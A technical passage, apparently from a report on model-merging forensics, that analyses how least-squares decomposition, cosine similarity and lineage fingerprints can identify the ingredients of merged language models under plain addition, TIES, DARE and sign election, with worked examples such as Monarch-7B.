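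If this explanation is right, a fixed threshold of 0.30 is too low for longer candidate lists, because three unrelated siblings would produce a gain of 0.33 and ten would produce 0.45. Including the base among the single candidates removes the problem, because the base is at a squared distance of 1 from the suspect and no mixture of these siblings gets closer. An auditor could also set the threshold by running the same candidate list on fine-tunes known not to be merges.

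### Missing candidates

If the suspect contains an ingredient u that isn't in the library, the fitted coefficients equal the true ones plus G⁻¹c, where c lists the inner products of u with the library vectors. If u is perpendicular to the whole library, the coefficients stay correct and u appears in the residual. If u is very similar to some entries, the fit attributes part of u to them, and the residual understates u's contribution.

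AlphaMonarch-7B is an example of the second case. When its parent Monarch-7B was missing from the list, the fit gave a grandparent a coefficient of 0.44. That coefficient reflects real ancestry, because Monarch-7B is itself a merge of models from the grandparent's generation. The gain was essentially zero with Monarch-7B on the list and below 0.30 without it, so the tool never reported a merge.

The auditor can't rely on the tool's general scan to supply the missing names, because it reports a probable merge only if the suspect matches base models from two different families. All of AlphaMonarch-7B's ancestors are Mistral fine-tunes, so the scan identified the family but didn't flag a merge.

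The scan is better at finding the base. Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on LineageBench, a set of 15 public models whose publishers had documented their parentage, and scored 13 of them. The lowest estimated probability of descent from a true parent was 0.94 and the highest from an unrelated model was 0.66, so the two groups didn't overlap. But they left wrong parents from the same family out of the unrelated pairs, because those models do share ancestry. The separation is therefore little evidence that the scan can distinguish close relatives, which a decomposition requires. The scan found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, which its developer made by expanding a 32-layer model to 48 layers.

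There is less evidence for decomposition itself. It comes from a preprint by two independent authors that tested three public models, all descended from Mistral-7B. One of the three was not a merge of the candidates on its list, and another, Monarch-7B, was made with a method that drops entries at random. The code and the sampled weights are public, so other researchers can check the results and add more merges.

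### Merges of unrelated base models

In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) ran a small test of finding a merged model's parents when those parents do not share a base. They took three separately pretrained image models with the same architecture, named ImageNet (after its dataset), DINO and MAE (after their training methods). They averaged the parameters of each pair equally, then fine-tuned five models from each of the three originals and three averages, 30 in all. To find the parents of each fine-tuned merge, they compared its raw weights with the mean weights of each original's five fine-tunes.

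| Averaged pair | Cosine with ImageNet | Cosine with DINO | Cosine with MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and DINO | 0.976 | 0.192 | −0.001 |
| ImageNet and MAE | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.524 |
| DINO and MAE | −0.001 | 0.303 | 0.940 |

For every merged model, the two candidates with the highest cosines were the right parents, even though the merged models had been fine-tuned afterward. This was easier than auditing related fine-tunes, because the originals' raw weights are almost perpendicular, so a model that isn't a parent scores close to zero. Horwitz and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and leave a full treatment of merged models to future work.

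A cosine is a poor estimate of a merge coefficient because it also depends on the lengths of the parents' weight vectors. Every merge here was half and half, but the first has cosines of 0.976 and 0.192 with its parents. If the parents are perpendicular, these cosines are proportional to the parents' lengths, so the ImageNet model's weight vector must be about five times as long as DINO's. Least squares takes length into account and would return about 0.5 for each parent. In each row, the squares of the two cosines add up to between 0.97 and 0.99, so the parents account for nearly all of the merged weights.

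### Compressing the library

Storing a full task vector for every library entry soon takes a lot of memory. Zeng and colleagues note that loading 72 fine-tuned copies of a small image model at once can take more than 200 gigabytes. They replace T task vectors with a smaller number M of *basis vectors* and approximate each original as a combination of them.

Principal component analysis gives the most accurate reconstruction because it finds the directions that capture the most squared length. But those directions mix tasks with positive and negative signs, so adding them to a model doesn't correspond to adding tasks. Zeng and colleagues instead make each basis vector a weighted average of task vectors, with only positive weights. On 20 image tasks, plain addition with half as many vectors scored 61.3%, slightly better than the 60.5% from all 20 task vectors. On a larger image model with eight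 tasks, halving the number of vectors lowered the score from 85.0% to 73.6%. On 12 language tasks, using a quarter as many vectors lowered the score from 75.9% to 73.3% for a merging method that selects the important weights, and from 62.6% to 47.2% for plain addition.

These results concern merging, and compressing a library makes it less useful for identification. The smallest possible squared reconstruction error is the sum of the T − M smallest eigenvalues of G. If all the task vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the eigenvalues are equal, and keeping half the vectors loses half the total squared length. So a library whose entries are easy to tell apart compresses badly. A basis vector that averages the law and medicine task vectors could show that a suspect model resembles one or the other, but the auditor would need the original vectors to decide which.

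Task vectors can keep their useful behaviour after compression discards much of their detail. Subtracting a task's original vector from the larger image model reduced average accuracy on that task to 19.0%, and subtracting a version rebuilt from half as many principal components reduced it to 17.8%. An auditor who wants to match checkpoints is better off keeping a sample of every vector's entries. A compressed modelDNA fingerprint takes about 1.5 megabytes, so a thousand would fit in 1.5 gigabytes, and each would still correspond to one named model.

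*Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) separates each task vector into a part it shares with the other vectors in a pool and a part unique to it. This could keep an audit from attributing to one entry what many entries share. But the division depends on the pool, so adding a second medical model to the library would move much of the first one's medical training from the unique part to the shared part.

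### From known checkpoints to kinds of training

In the experiments described so far, the suspect model inherited weights from the candidates that the regression was meant to find, so the results only support using it to find matches from the same training run. An auditor may instead want to know what mixture of data went into a separate run, and the regression is largely untested for that purpose.

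The signal is weak even in a favourable case. Suppose fine-tuning on law and medicine together changes the weights by exactly the sum of the changes from two separate runs, one on each subject. These two changes are equally long, and each has a cosine of 0.2 with the matching library entry and 0 with the other. If the library vectors are perpendicular to each other and have that same length, both coefficients are 0.2 and the residual contains 96% of the squared length. The coefficients also measure how far each kind of data moved the weights, which may differ from its share of the examples. If the data were half law and half medicine but the medical text moved the weights twice as far, the coefficients would be 0.2 for law and 0.4 for medicine.

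Some researchers have estimated data mixtures without using weight differences. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes Data Proportion Detection, which estimates a model's training mixture from the mix of domains in the text it generates and a known relationship between training mixtures and performance.

The closest direct test on weights is by Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*. They assume that the auditor has the base model, the fine-tuned model and a small set of labelled examples from every domain that might be in the training data. WARP builds 15 intermediate models by mixing the two sets of weights in changing proportions. At each one, it computes the gradient for every example and measures how far a training step on that example would move the model towards the fine-tuned weights:

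score = ⟨−gradient, v⟩ / |v|,

where v points from the intermediate model to the fine-tuned one. After rescaling the scores at each step, it averages them by domain. A simple formula then converts the averages into shares that add up to 1. Alternatively, a small neural network does so after training on short fine-tunes with known mixtures.

On a straight line between two models, v points in the direction of the weight difference D. Up to the step size, the negative gradient for a domain near the base is the task vector that one step of training on that domain would produce. WARP therefore comes close to comparing D with a library of one-step task vectors. The simple formula uses only these comparisons, so it doesn't correct for overlap between domains as G⁻¹ would. The neural network could learn to make that correction.

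Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models, BERT and GPT-2 Small, on 40 different mixtures for each of four datasets, using 5,000 examples per run. The table gives the average error in a domain's share, in percentage points.

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Guess equal shares | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| Test individual examples for membership in the training data | 6.3 | 14.1 |
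| WARP, simple formula | 8.6 | 12.7 |
| WARP, neural network | 4.6 | 10.4 |

The weights contain information about the mixture, but for GPT-2 Small the best version's error was only about a third lower than that of guessing equal shares. Using real training checkpoints instead of interpolated ones made the neural-network version worse, with errors of 7.4 and 12.1 points. For these models, at least, having the training history would not have helped an auditor.

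The experiment was also easier than dividing a modern chat model's training into medicine, code and refusals. Each "domain" was one class within a single dataset, such as a star rating in Yelp reviews. Changing the mixture therefore changed how often each label appeared, and a classifier can learn label frequencies without learning anything else specific to a domain. All the training data came from the listed classes, and the labelled examples came from the same source. If a fifth of the data had come from elsewhere, WARP would still have assigned that fifth to the listed domains, because its shares always add up to 1.

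## How summing and averaging dilute each task's trace

The more models a developer merges, the harder each one is to find by comparing the result with a single library entry. Take T perpendicular task vectors of length 1, all added with the same merge coefficient λ. The weight difference D has an inner product of λ with each of them and a length of λ√T, so

cos(D, τᵢ) = λ / (λ√T) = 1/√T.

If the task vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the merged vector and each task vector is 0.71 for two models, 0.35 for eight and 0.22 for twenty. Summing and averaging give the same cosine because they differ only in scale. Merges of this size are realistic. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) took 12 public fine-tunes of each of four language models and merged them in groups of 2 to 12. Under the same assumptions, each model in the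 12-model merges would have a cosine of 0.29.

The fitted coefficients don't shrink in this way. If the task vectors are perpendicular, each coefficient equals λ no matter how many models are merged, even if the library contains only one of them. Averaging twenty models makes λ only 0.05, but a sample of 500,000 weights would still estimate it with a standard error of about 0.0003 if the other nineteen vectors behaved like independent noise. In practice, most of the error comes from similarity between the merged models.

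### Overlap, cancellation and unequal lengths

Suppose a merge combines T task vectors, and every pair of them has a cosine of ρ. Each ingredient has a cosine of √((1 + (T − 1)ρ)/T) with the merge. A fine-tune that isn't in the merge, but also has a cosine of ρ with each ingredient, has a cosine of ρ√T/√(1 + (T − 1)ρ) with the merge. The table uses ρ = 0.1, about what McClendon found for two specialists trained on one benchmark. In that experiment, no type of weight matrix had a cosine above 0.12.

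| Models merged | Ingredient, ρ = 0 | Ingredient, ρ = 0.1 | Absent fine-tune, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Overlap raises the scores of both ingredients and absent models, because summing reinforces whatever the vectors share. A merge of twenty fine-tunes scores 0.26 against a model it doesn't contain, whereas an ordinary fine-tune would score 0.10. An auditor who suspects a merge should therefore include merges of other fine-tunes in the null distribution. These take very little compute to make, since merging needs no training. Projecting out the shared component also helps. If the auditor knew it exactly, the scores would return to 1/√T for ingredients and 0 for absent models.

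Task vectors can also cancel each other's traces. Suppose two task vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0.5, and a developer adds the first once and subtracts the second twice. The inner product of D with the first vector is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, so a test using only that vector misses it, even though the developer added it at full strength. A fit with both vectors returns the correct coefficients, 1 and −2.

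When task vectors differ in length, the shorter ones have a lower cosine with the merge. In *DisTaC*, Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025) show that if two vectors are perpendicular and the ratio of the shorter length to the longer is δ, the merge has a cosine of δ/√(1 + δ²) with the shorter and 1/√(1 + δ²) with the longer. When they fine-tuned CLIP models on eight image tasks, raising the learning rate tenfold for the same number of steps made the task vectors five to seven times longer, with a similar gap throughout the network. If one of eight perpendicular vectors is that much longer than the rest, the other seven have cosines of only 0.13 to 0.18 with the sum, instead of 0.35, although their fitted coefficients don't change.

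A merge in which one task vector is much longer than the others also performs worse, so developers have a reason to even out the lengths before merging. Yoshida and colleagues recommend shrinking the long vector, then training the shortened model to imitate the original. This makes the other ingredients easier to find, but the retrained ingredient no longer exactly matches its published checkpoint, and part of the mismatch ends up in the fit residual.

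Dilution can also vary between matrices. The method in *Assembly of Experts* (2025), which produced DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera, can restrict merging to a chosen subset of the weight matrices, or to those that differ between the parents by more than a threshold. A whole-model cosine averages over merged and unmerged matrices, so the auditor should also compute it for each matrix.

LoRA adapters add a further complication, because some developers average the B matrices and the A matrices separately to keep the merged file small. Alipour and Mohammadi Amiri (2025), in *Towards Reversible Model Merging for Low-Rank Weights*, give the example of a matrix with 1,024 rows and columns. At rank 16, the two averaged factors have 32,768 entries, while the full product has about a million. For two adapters, the separate averages give

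½(B₁ + B₂) · ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁).

The last two products belong to neither fine-tune. If all the products are perpendicular and equally long, each real task vector has a cosine of 1/T with the merge instead of 1/√T. For eight adapters that cosine is 0.125, and even a library containing all eight task vectors leaves 87.5% of the merge's squared length unexplained. The effect is weaker for adapters whose A matrices are still close to a shared starting point. An auditor who has the adapters can also add the mixed products to the library and fit them.

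### What it takes to recover an ingredient

A merged model may still have a skill even if its weight change has a low cosine with that task's vector. *HR-Merge* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which this cosine did not track the merged model's accuracy on the task. The strongest directions of change seem more informative. *No Task Left Behind* (2025) measures how much of each task's weight change lies within the leading singular directions of the merged change. The values ranged from 0.75 to 0.87, and tasks with higher values gained more accuracy from the merge (a correlation of 0.88). This measure could be used to test whether a task is part of a merge, but a merge of many models has many leading directions, so an auditor would first need to know how high tasks outside the merge score.

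Several groups have gone further and restored single-task performance from a merge. Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression*, summed the task vectors of CLIP models. For each task they then kept some entries of the sum and set the rest to zero. The masked models regained more than 99% of single-task accuracy. The method, called TALL-masks, keeps an entry when

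|τₜ| ≥ λₜ · |τ(sum) − τₜ|,

where τₜ is the original task vector and λₜ is a threshold (not a merge coefficient) chosen by accuracy on validation data. Computing the mask therefore requires the very vector that an auditor would be looking for.

Their control experiment is better evidence that merging leaves the task vectors intact. They fine-tuned each of eight tasks on a separate eighth of the weights, so that summing could not overwrite anything. The merged model still kept only 76.6% of single-task accuracy, almost the same as the 77.0% for ordinary fine-tunes. Since every task vector was intact in the controlled merge, the loss there came from the tasks interfering with each other's behaviour.

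These masks are a poor test of whether a weight difference contains a library vector, because they can make even an unrelated weight difference resemble it. With λₜ = 1, the rule keeps an entry only if it is zero or has the same sign as the library vector's entry, and is at most twice as large. If the entries of both vectors are drawn independently from the same zero-mean normal distribution, their cosine is about 0 before masking and 0.54 afterwards.

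*Learning to Recover Task Experts from a Multi-Task Merged Model* describes a method that raised the accuracy of a model made by averaging 30 CLIP fine-tunes from 64.2% to 97.9% of the separate models' accuracy. A small network learns an offset for each task from the original models' weights and adds it to the merged weights. The method also needs 64 example inputs per task to recognise which task a new input belongs to.

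Most of the recovered information must come from the offsets. For an average of eight perpendicular task vectors, the offset needed to restore one model exactly is 94% as long as that model's task vector. The method's results on new tasks fit this explanation. In a merge of six models, the method raised accuracy on the models' own tasks from 63.7% to 90.4%, but only from 57.8% to 63.4% on two tasks with no original model to learn from.

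The other two methods also need the originals. In *HR-Merge*, the merged model started at 93.3% of single-task accuracy. Taking the difference between an original model and the merge, and adding back the largest 10% of its entries, raised this to 99.1%. This shows which entries the merge lacks, but finding them requires the original model. Alipour and Mohammadi Amiri compute at least two shared components and a set of coefficients from all the original adapters, and store these instead of a single merge, in a method they call reversible.

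If the library lacks only one of the merged task vectors, and that vector is perpendicular to the rest, the fit residual is the missing vector multiplied by its merge coefficient. The auditor can therefore recover the vector, up to scale, without the fine-tuned model it came from. The auditor could add the residual to the base model at several strengths and test what the resulting models do. If two or more vectors are missing, the residual is a weighted sum of them, and the auditor can't separate them arithmetically.

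### Lineage fingerprints

Tests for a model's lineage can give a merged model's parents very high scores, which seems to contradict the dilution described above. *AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares a merged model with its three parents. Its fingerprint uses 60 pairs of prompts that differ in one word, and records how the model's attention (how much each word draws on the others) shifts between the two prompts. The table compares this fingerprint with four earlier ones.

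| Fingerprint | Based on | Shisa-gamma-7b-v1 | WizardMath-7b-1.1 | Abel-7b-002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights | 0.9992 | 0.9990 | 0.9989 |
| ICS | Weights | 0.9992 | 0.9988 | 0.9988 |
| Logits | Outputs | 0.9933 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| REEF | Activations | 0.9635 | 0.9526 | 0.9374 |
| AttnDiff | Attention | 0.9726 | 0.9561 | 0.9996 |

PCS is the cosine of the raw weights, and its scores imply that the parents share a base. A cosine of 0.9989 is an angle of 2.7 degrees. If every parent is within that angle of the merge, any two parents are within 5.4 degrees of each other, a cosine of at least 0.995. As with NeuralPipe, scores this high aren't evidence of merging, because a fine-tune of the same base that wasn't in the merge would probably have scored above 0.99 too.

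The comparison doesn't include such a sibling, and neither does the wider test, because its unrelated models came from other architectures and families. In that test, AttnDiff separated 36 relatives of Llama-2-7B from 33 unrelated models with an AUROC of 0.988. These results show that an auditor can use the fingerprints to recognise a model family after merging. The auditor has to subtract the base to find out which members of the family went into the merge.

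The same comparison includes FuseLLM-7b, which combines its source models through their output distributions instead of their weights. Its PCS was 0.9997 with Llama-2-7b but 0.02 and 0.00 with its other two sources, OpenLLaMA and MPT. As with distillation, FuseLLM's weight difference contains no library vector from OpenLLaMA or MPT, even though both influenced its training.

### Training after a merge

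Developers can fine-tune a merged model further. The weight difference is then

D = λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + u,

where u is the change from the later training. It acts like any other ingredient missing from the library, lowering the cosines of the rest and shifting the fitted coefficients wherever it overlaps with the library.

How much this matters depends on the length of u. *AttnDiff* provides the closest evidence. It measured PCS between Llama-2-7B and models that other developers had trained further from it. PCS was 0.9985 for Vicuna (370 million tokens of further training), 0.9390 for Chinese-LLaMA-2 (13 billion) and 0.5301 for CodeLLaMA (500 billion). If each model's weight vector is as long as Llama-2-7B's, the changes were about 5%, 35% and 97% of that length.

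Suppose a developer merges eight perpendicular task vectors, each 6% as long as the base weights, at a coefficient of 0.3, and then trains the result by one of the amounts in the table. The cosines assume u is perpendicular to the library. The last column shows how far a one-vector projection coefficient would move if u instead had a cosine of 0.05 with the entry.

| Later training comparable to | Length of u | Cosine of each ingredient with D | Shift in a coefficient of 0.3 |
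|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.35 | 0 |
| Vicuna | 5% | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 | 35% | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| CodeLLaMA | 97% | 0.02 | 0.81 |

A decomposition should therefore survive ordinary fine-tuning after a merge. But after billions of tokens of further training, a slight overlap can produce a coefficient as large as a real ingredient's. These figures are only a rough guide, because the Llama-2 models weren't merges and the length of a change depends on both the learning rate and the amount of data. One model trained on 5 million tokens had moved slightly further than Vicuna.

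The weights alone don't show whether a large residual comes from later training or from an ingredient that the auditor doesn't have. Searching the residual again with the same library can't help, because the residual is already perpendicular to every entry. If the developer kept the merged checkpoint from before the later training, subtracting it from the final weights separates the two.

### Merges that keep the experts separate

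Some merges avoid dilution in part of the network by storing several versions of it. The design in He, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *RouteMark*, adds the attention changes of N fine-tuned models in the usual way. It keeps their changes to the feed-forward layers as separate experts, and a trained router decides how strongly to use each one:

θ(feed-forward) = θ₀ + α₁Δ₁ + α₂Δ₂ + … + α_NΔ_N.

The α's add up to 1. Because they can change with the input, the feed-forward layers have no single weight difference to decompose, but an auditor with the model's files can read each Δ separately. A copied expert should have a cosine of 1 with the matching part of its library vector, even if the cosine in the attention layers has fallen to 1/√N. If the developer fixes the α's and ships only the combined weights, the result is an ordinary weighted sum.

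A developer who wants to hide a copied expert can reorder its hidden units, prune it or train it further. *RouteMark* therefore identifies experts by which inputs the router uses them for. It runs inputs from each task through the model and records the router's average score for each expert in each layer. An expert trained on traffic signs, for example, should get its highest scores on traffic signs. He et al. report that these score profiles survive fine-tuning, pruning and reordering in merged CLIP models.

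The profiles depend on both the router and the expert, so an auditor can use them to show that one routed model reuses experts from another. They can't be used to match a routed model to an ordinary checkpoint in the auditor's library, because an ordinary checkpoint has no router and therefore no profile.

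## Trimming, random dropping and sign election in merges

Least squares recovers the coefficients of a plain merge because the weight difference is exactly λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …. Many developers instead delete most of each task vector's entries before adding, or use sign election to choose one sign for each weight across the models. The weight difference is then no longer an exact combination of the task vectors in a library. Random deletion greatly lowers the cosine similarity to those vectors but leaves the fitted coefficients nearly right, while sign election can shift the fitted coefficients away from those used in the merge.

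### TIES and DARE

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, wanted to stop merged models from interfering with each other. Fine-tuning changes many weights that hardly matter to the task, and averaging these in weakens a change that another model needs. Models also move the same weight in opposite directions, so their changes cancel. TIES has three steps:

1. Trim: keep the largest entries of each task vector and set the rest to zero.
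2. Elect: for each weight, add up the trimmed entries of all the models and take the sign of the total.
3. Merge: for each weight, average the nonzero entries that have the elected sign and ignore the others.

The developer then multiplies the result by λ and adds it to the base. The default recipe keeps the top 20% of entries and sets λ to 1. Across eleven tasks, models that kept only that 20% did about as well as the full fine-tunes. Flipping the signs of those large entries made the models steadily worse, while flipping the signs of the rest had little effect.

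With settings tuned on held-out data, TIES scored 76.9 on a merge of seven T5-large fine-tunes, compared with 73.3 for plain addition. On a merge of eight fine-tunes of a small CLIP model, it scored 73.6, compared with 70.1. With the default settings, TIES scored 12 points higher than plain addition on the CLIP model but 3.5 points lower on T5-base.

DARE, from Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, ignores the size of the entries. It sets each entry to zero with probability p and multiplies the remaining ones by 1/(1 − p). The expected value of an entry δ is then

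p · 0 + (1 − p) · δ/(1 − p) = δ.

Each output of a layer is a sum of thousands of such entries, each multiplied by an input, so the expected output stays the same and much of the random error averages out. With 90% of its changes dropped, WizardMath-7B's internal features still had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the originals. Without the rescaling, the similarity fell to about 0.68. Larger models tolerated more dropping. WizardMath-70B still performed well with 99% of its changes dropped, but the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions failed.

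DARE improved merging less than the paper's headline gains suggest. A merge of WizardLM-13B and WizardMath-13B scored 66.26 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, against 64.22 for WizardMath alone. The same merge without DARE scored 66.34, so the gain came from merging. DARE helped more when followed by TIES, raising the pair's score from 15.77 with TIES alone to 36.16.

### Current variants

Arcee AI's *mergekit*, a widely used merging toolkit, offers DARE with plain addition (`dare_linear`) and with sign election (`dare_ties`). It also offers two later methods, DELLA and Model Breadcrumbs, with and without sign election. According to PaddlePaddle's documentation, DELLA keeps each entry with a probability that depends on its size. Model Breadcrumbs removes both the largest and the smallest changes. Hugging Face's *Model merge* documentation describes pruning LoRA adapters by size or at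 random, with optional rescaling, so an auditor can't assume that the remaining entries were scaled up.

These methods are no longer clearly the best choice. In *SimMerge*, Bolton, Aakanksha and colleagues (2026) merged 240 pairs of 7-billion-parameter models in three ways. A weighted average was best for 96 pairs, slerp for 88 and TIES for 56. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) found that averaging, plain addition, TIES and DARE with TIES gave very similar results on their larger models, which had up to 64 billion parameters.

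*Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (Xia, 2026) compared merging methods on eight image tasks. TIES scored 77.57%, plain addition 75.23% and DARE 74.91%, while six newer methods scored between 86.6% and 89.5%. Xia's own method, which removes from each task vector the input directions that the other tasks change most, scored highest. But on fine-tunes of the language model RoBERTa-large, it scored 31.43 against 59.70 for plain addition. A difference in scaling explains part of that gap. Auditors of language models should still expect to encounter the older methods, partly because merges made with them remain on public hubs.

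### How deletion lowers the cosine

Suppose trimming leaves a fraction q of a task vector's squared length. Call the full vector t and the trimmed one t̂. Their inner product includes only the remaining entries, so it is q|t|², and the length of t̂ is √q·|t|. The cosine is therefore

q|t|² / (√q·|t|·|t|) = √q.

The projection coefficient is q, so an auditor who reads it as a merge coefficient will underestimate how strongly the developer applied the model. The same formula applies to Xia's method, because removing directions is also a projection. Xia's method kept 77.8% of each vector's length on average, so the cosine between a projected vector and the original is typically 0.78.

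DARE's rescaling keeps the expected inner product at |t|² but raises the expected squared length to |t|²/(1 − p). In a large model both quantities are close to their expected values, so the cosine is about √(1 − p), which is 0.77 at p = 0.4 and 0.32 at p = 0.9.

The table compares the two methods when the entries of t follow a normal distribution. Task vectors with more extreme entries would keep more of their length under trimming. The DARE column doesn't depend on the distribution.

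| Entries kept | Cosine after trimming the smallest | Cosine after DARE |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| 20% | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 0.29 | 0.10 |

At its default setting, which keeps the largest 20% of entries, TIES weakens an auditor's match less than merging two models does. Model Breadcrumbs removes a small share of the largest entries, which weakens the match more than the size of the cut suggests. In a normal distribution, the largest 1% of entries hold 8% of the squared length, slightly more than the smallest 50% combined.

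DARE's random dropping and the addition of several models both lower a task vector's cosine with the merge, and the two effects multiply. If eight perpendicular task vectors of equal length are merged after DARE drops 90% of their entries, each original vector has a cosine of √(0.1/8), or about 0.11, with the result. Dropping affects the fitted coefficients much less. For a single vector at p = 0.9, the coefficient can be estimated from a sample of 500,000 normally distributed entries with a standard error of about 0.007. The fit residual is still three times as long as the task vector, so an auditor who judges the match by its residual would reject a model whose coefficient is almost exactly right.

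Dropping more easily hides a same-task match, because its cosine is lower to begin with. Separate LoRA runs on one image task had cosines of around 0.2, and DARE at p = 0.9 would reduce that to 0.06, which unrelated dense fine-tunes could easily reach. The auditor can account for this by applying the same dropping to the models in the null distribution. If the suspect is a single fine-tune rather than a merge, the auditor can avoid the reduction entirely by comparing only the positions where the suspect's weight difference is nonzero.

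### A worked example of sign election

Take two models with four weights each, and let TIES keep half the entries.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Task vector | (4, 1, −3, 0.5) | (−2, 3, −1, 0.2) |
| After trimming | (4, 0, −3, 0) | (−2, 3, 0, 0) |

The trimmed entries add up to (2, 3, −3, 0), so the elected signs are plus, plus and minus, with no sign for the last weight. Only the first weight has entries with opposite signs, 4 and −2. The 4 is larger in magnitude, so TIES discards the −2. Each of the first three weights then has one entry left to average, and the merged vector is (4, 3, −3, 0). Adding the untrimmed vectors would have given (2, 4, −4, 0.7).

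| | Cosine with first | Cosine with second | Fitted coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.79 | 0.54 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| TIES | 0.94 | 0.18 | 1.10, 0.43 |

Trimming alone would have left the second vector with a cosine of 0.96 to its original, so it can't explain the fall from 0.54 to 0.18. Most of the fall comes from the first weight, which the merge moves by 4 in the opposite direction to the second model's change. An auditor with both vectors would conclude that the developer had applied the first model more than twice as strongly as the second, although the recipe treated them equally.

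### Are these merges linear in expectation?

Bin Adil and Aamir argue that TIES and DARE break the linear formula for individual entries but preserve it in expectation. The deviations would then make the fit residual larger without biasing the coefficients.

A linear model is correct for DARE with plain addition. Rescaling keeps the expected value of each entry equal to its original value, so the expected merge is exactly λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …. The auditor sees only one random draw, but the errors largely cancel over hundreds of thousands of sampled entries. If the software doesn't rescale, each coefficient is multiplied by 1 − p, and the model is still linear.

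Sign election is deterministic, so "in expectation" can only mean on average over the weights. Suppose two task vectors have independent, normally distributed entries, and the developer elects signs without trimming. If the merge were linear on average, the two coefficients would be equal in every row of this table. The middle column is for software that adds the entries with the winning sign, and the last column is for the original rule, which averages them.

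| Length of second vector relative to first | Coefficients if agreeing entries are added | Coefficients if agreeing entries are averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.07, 1.07 | 0.66, 0.66 |
| Half | 1.11, 0.90 | 0.78, 0.33 |
| One fifth | 1.06, 0.69 | 0.78, −0.36 |

The longer vector determines most of the elected signs, so the fit overstates it relative to the shorter one. With averaging, the shorter vector's coefficient can turn negative, because averaging cuts the longer vector's entry to about half where the two entries have the same sign but leaves it unchanged where they differ. The merge then moves against the shorter vector overall, and an auditor would infer that the developer had subtracted a model they had added. More data doesn't remove this bias.

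Trimming reduces the problem by making collisions rarer. If each of two models keeps its largest 20% of entries, at independent positions, only 4% of positions have an entry from both. The coefficients in the last row then become 0.62 and 0.40. With eight models, however, only 21% of the kept entries are at a position that no other model kept. Yadav and colleagues found opposing signs even among models trained on the same task.

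So the claim holds for random dropping, but it holds for sign election only when the merged vectors rarely disagree. Bin Adil and Aamir's evidence for the claim comes from a merge of vectors that rarely disagree.

### Monarch-7B

Monarch-7B is a `dare_ties` merge of three fine-tunes of Mistral-7B-v0.1. The recipe in mlabonne's *Monarch 7B* gives each parent a merge coefficient and a density, the share of entries that DARE keeps. Bin Adil and Aamir fitted the merge from sampled weights.

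| Parent | Density | Published coefficient | Recovered coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniTruthyBeagle-7B-v0 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.371 |
| NeuBeagle-7B | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.347 |
| NeuralOmniBeagle-7B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.291 |

The largest error was 0.011, and the base model's coefficient was −0.01, close to the correct value of zero. The tool still labeled the result "ambiguous" because the gain over the best single parent was 0.219, below the required 0.30.

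The fitted coefficients are consistent with the software having taken a weighted sum of the entries left at each position. If it had averaged them instead, using the published coefficients as weights, positions with only one remaining entry would have received that parent's change at full strength. Ignoring sign conflicts, the fitted coefficients would then have been about 0.54, 0.51 and 0.47 for the parents and roughly −0.5 for the base.

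These results are much weaker evidence about sign election, because two of the parents have nearly parallel task vectors. If the entries are normally distributed, their cosine of 0.987 means that their signs differ at only 5% of positions, compared with 50% for perpendicular vectors, so sign election rarely had a conflict between them to resolve. A merge of a law model and a medicine model would test the claim properly.

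Bin Adil and Aamir blame the low gain on the noise from DARE, which they describe as comparable in size to the task vectors. For parents with equally long task vectors, and leaving sign election aside, the noise has a squared length of

λ₁²·p₁/(1 − p₁) + λ₂²·p₂/(1 − p₂) + λ₃²·p₃/(1 − p₃) = 0.21

times that of one task vector. No choice of coefficients can remove it, so it is part of the residual for the mixture and for every single parent, and it does hold the gain down. But it can't be the whole explanation. With perpendicular parents, the same recipe would have a gain of about 0.75 if the tool compares squared residuals, or 0.50 if it compares their lengths. Either would pass the threshold. Monarch-7B failed because its parents are also so alike that one of them by itself is already a good approximation to the mixture.

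Lowering the threshold enough to flag Monarch-7B would also flag ordinary sibling fine-tunes, which score higher, at around 0.25, so the auditor needs a different kind of evidence.

### Tests that use the deleted entries

Random dropping leaves marks that ordinary training doesn't, and Bin Adil and Aamir suggest looking for one of them in the fit residual. At p = 0.4, an entry that would have contributed λt to the merge contributes either nothing or 1.67λt, so the error is −λt or +0.67λt. The errors are largest where the parents' changes are largest, and there is no particular reason to expect this pattern from later fine-tuning. An auditor could check whether the squared residual at each position rises with the squared entries of the suspected parents' task vectors, then run the same check on siblings known not to be merges and compare the results.

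A merged weight stays exactly at its base value if DARE dropped its difference from every ingredient model. A drop rate of p = 0.9 leaves 90% of one model's weight differences at zero, and a merge of eight such models leaves 0.9⁸, or 43%, at zero. For Monarch-7B, the expected share is only 0.35 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 5.6%.

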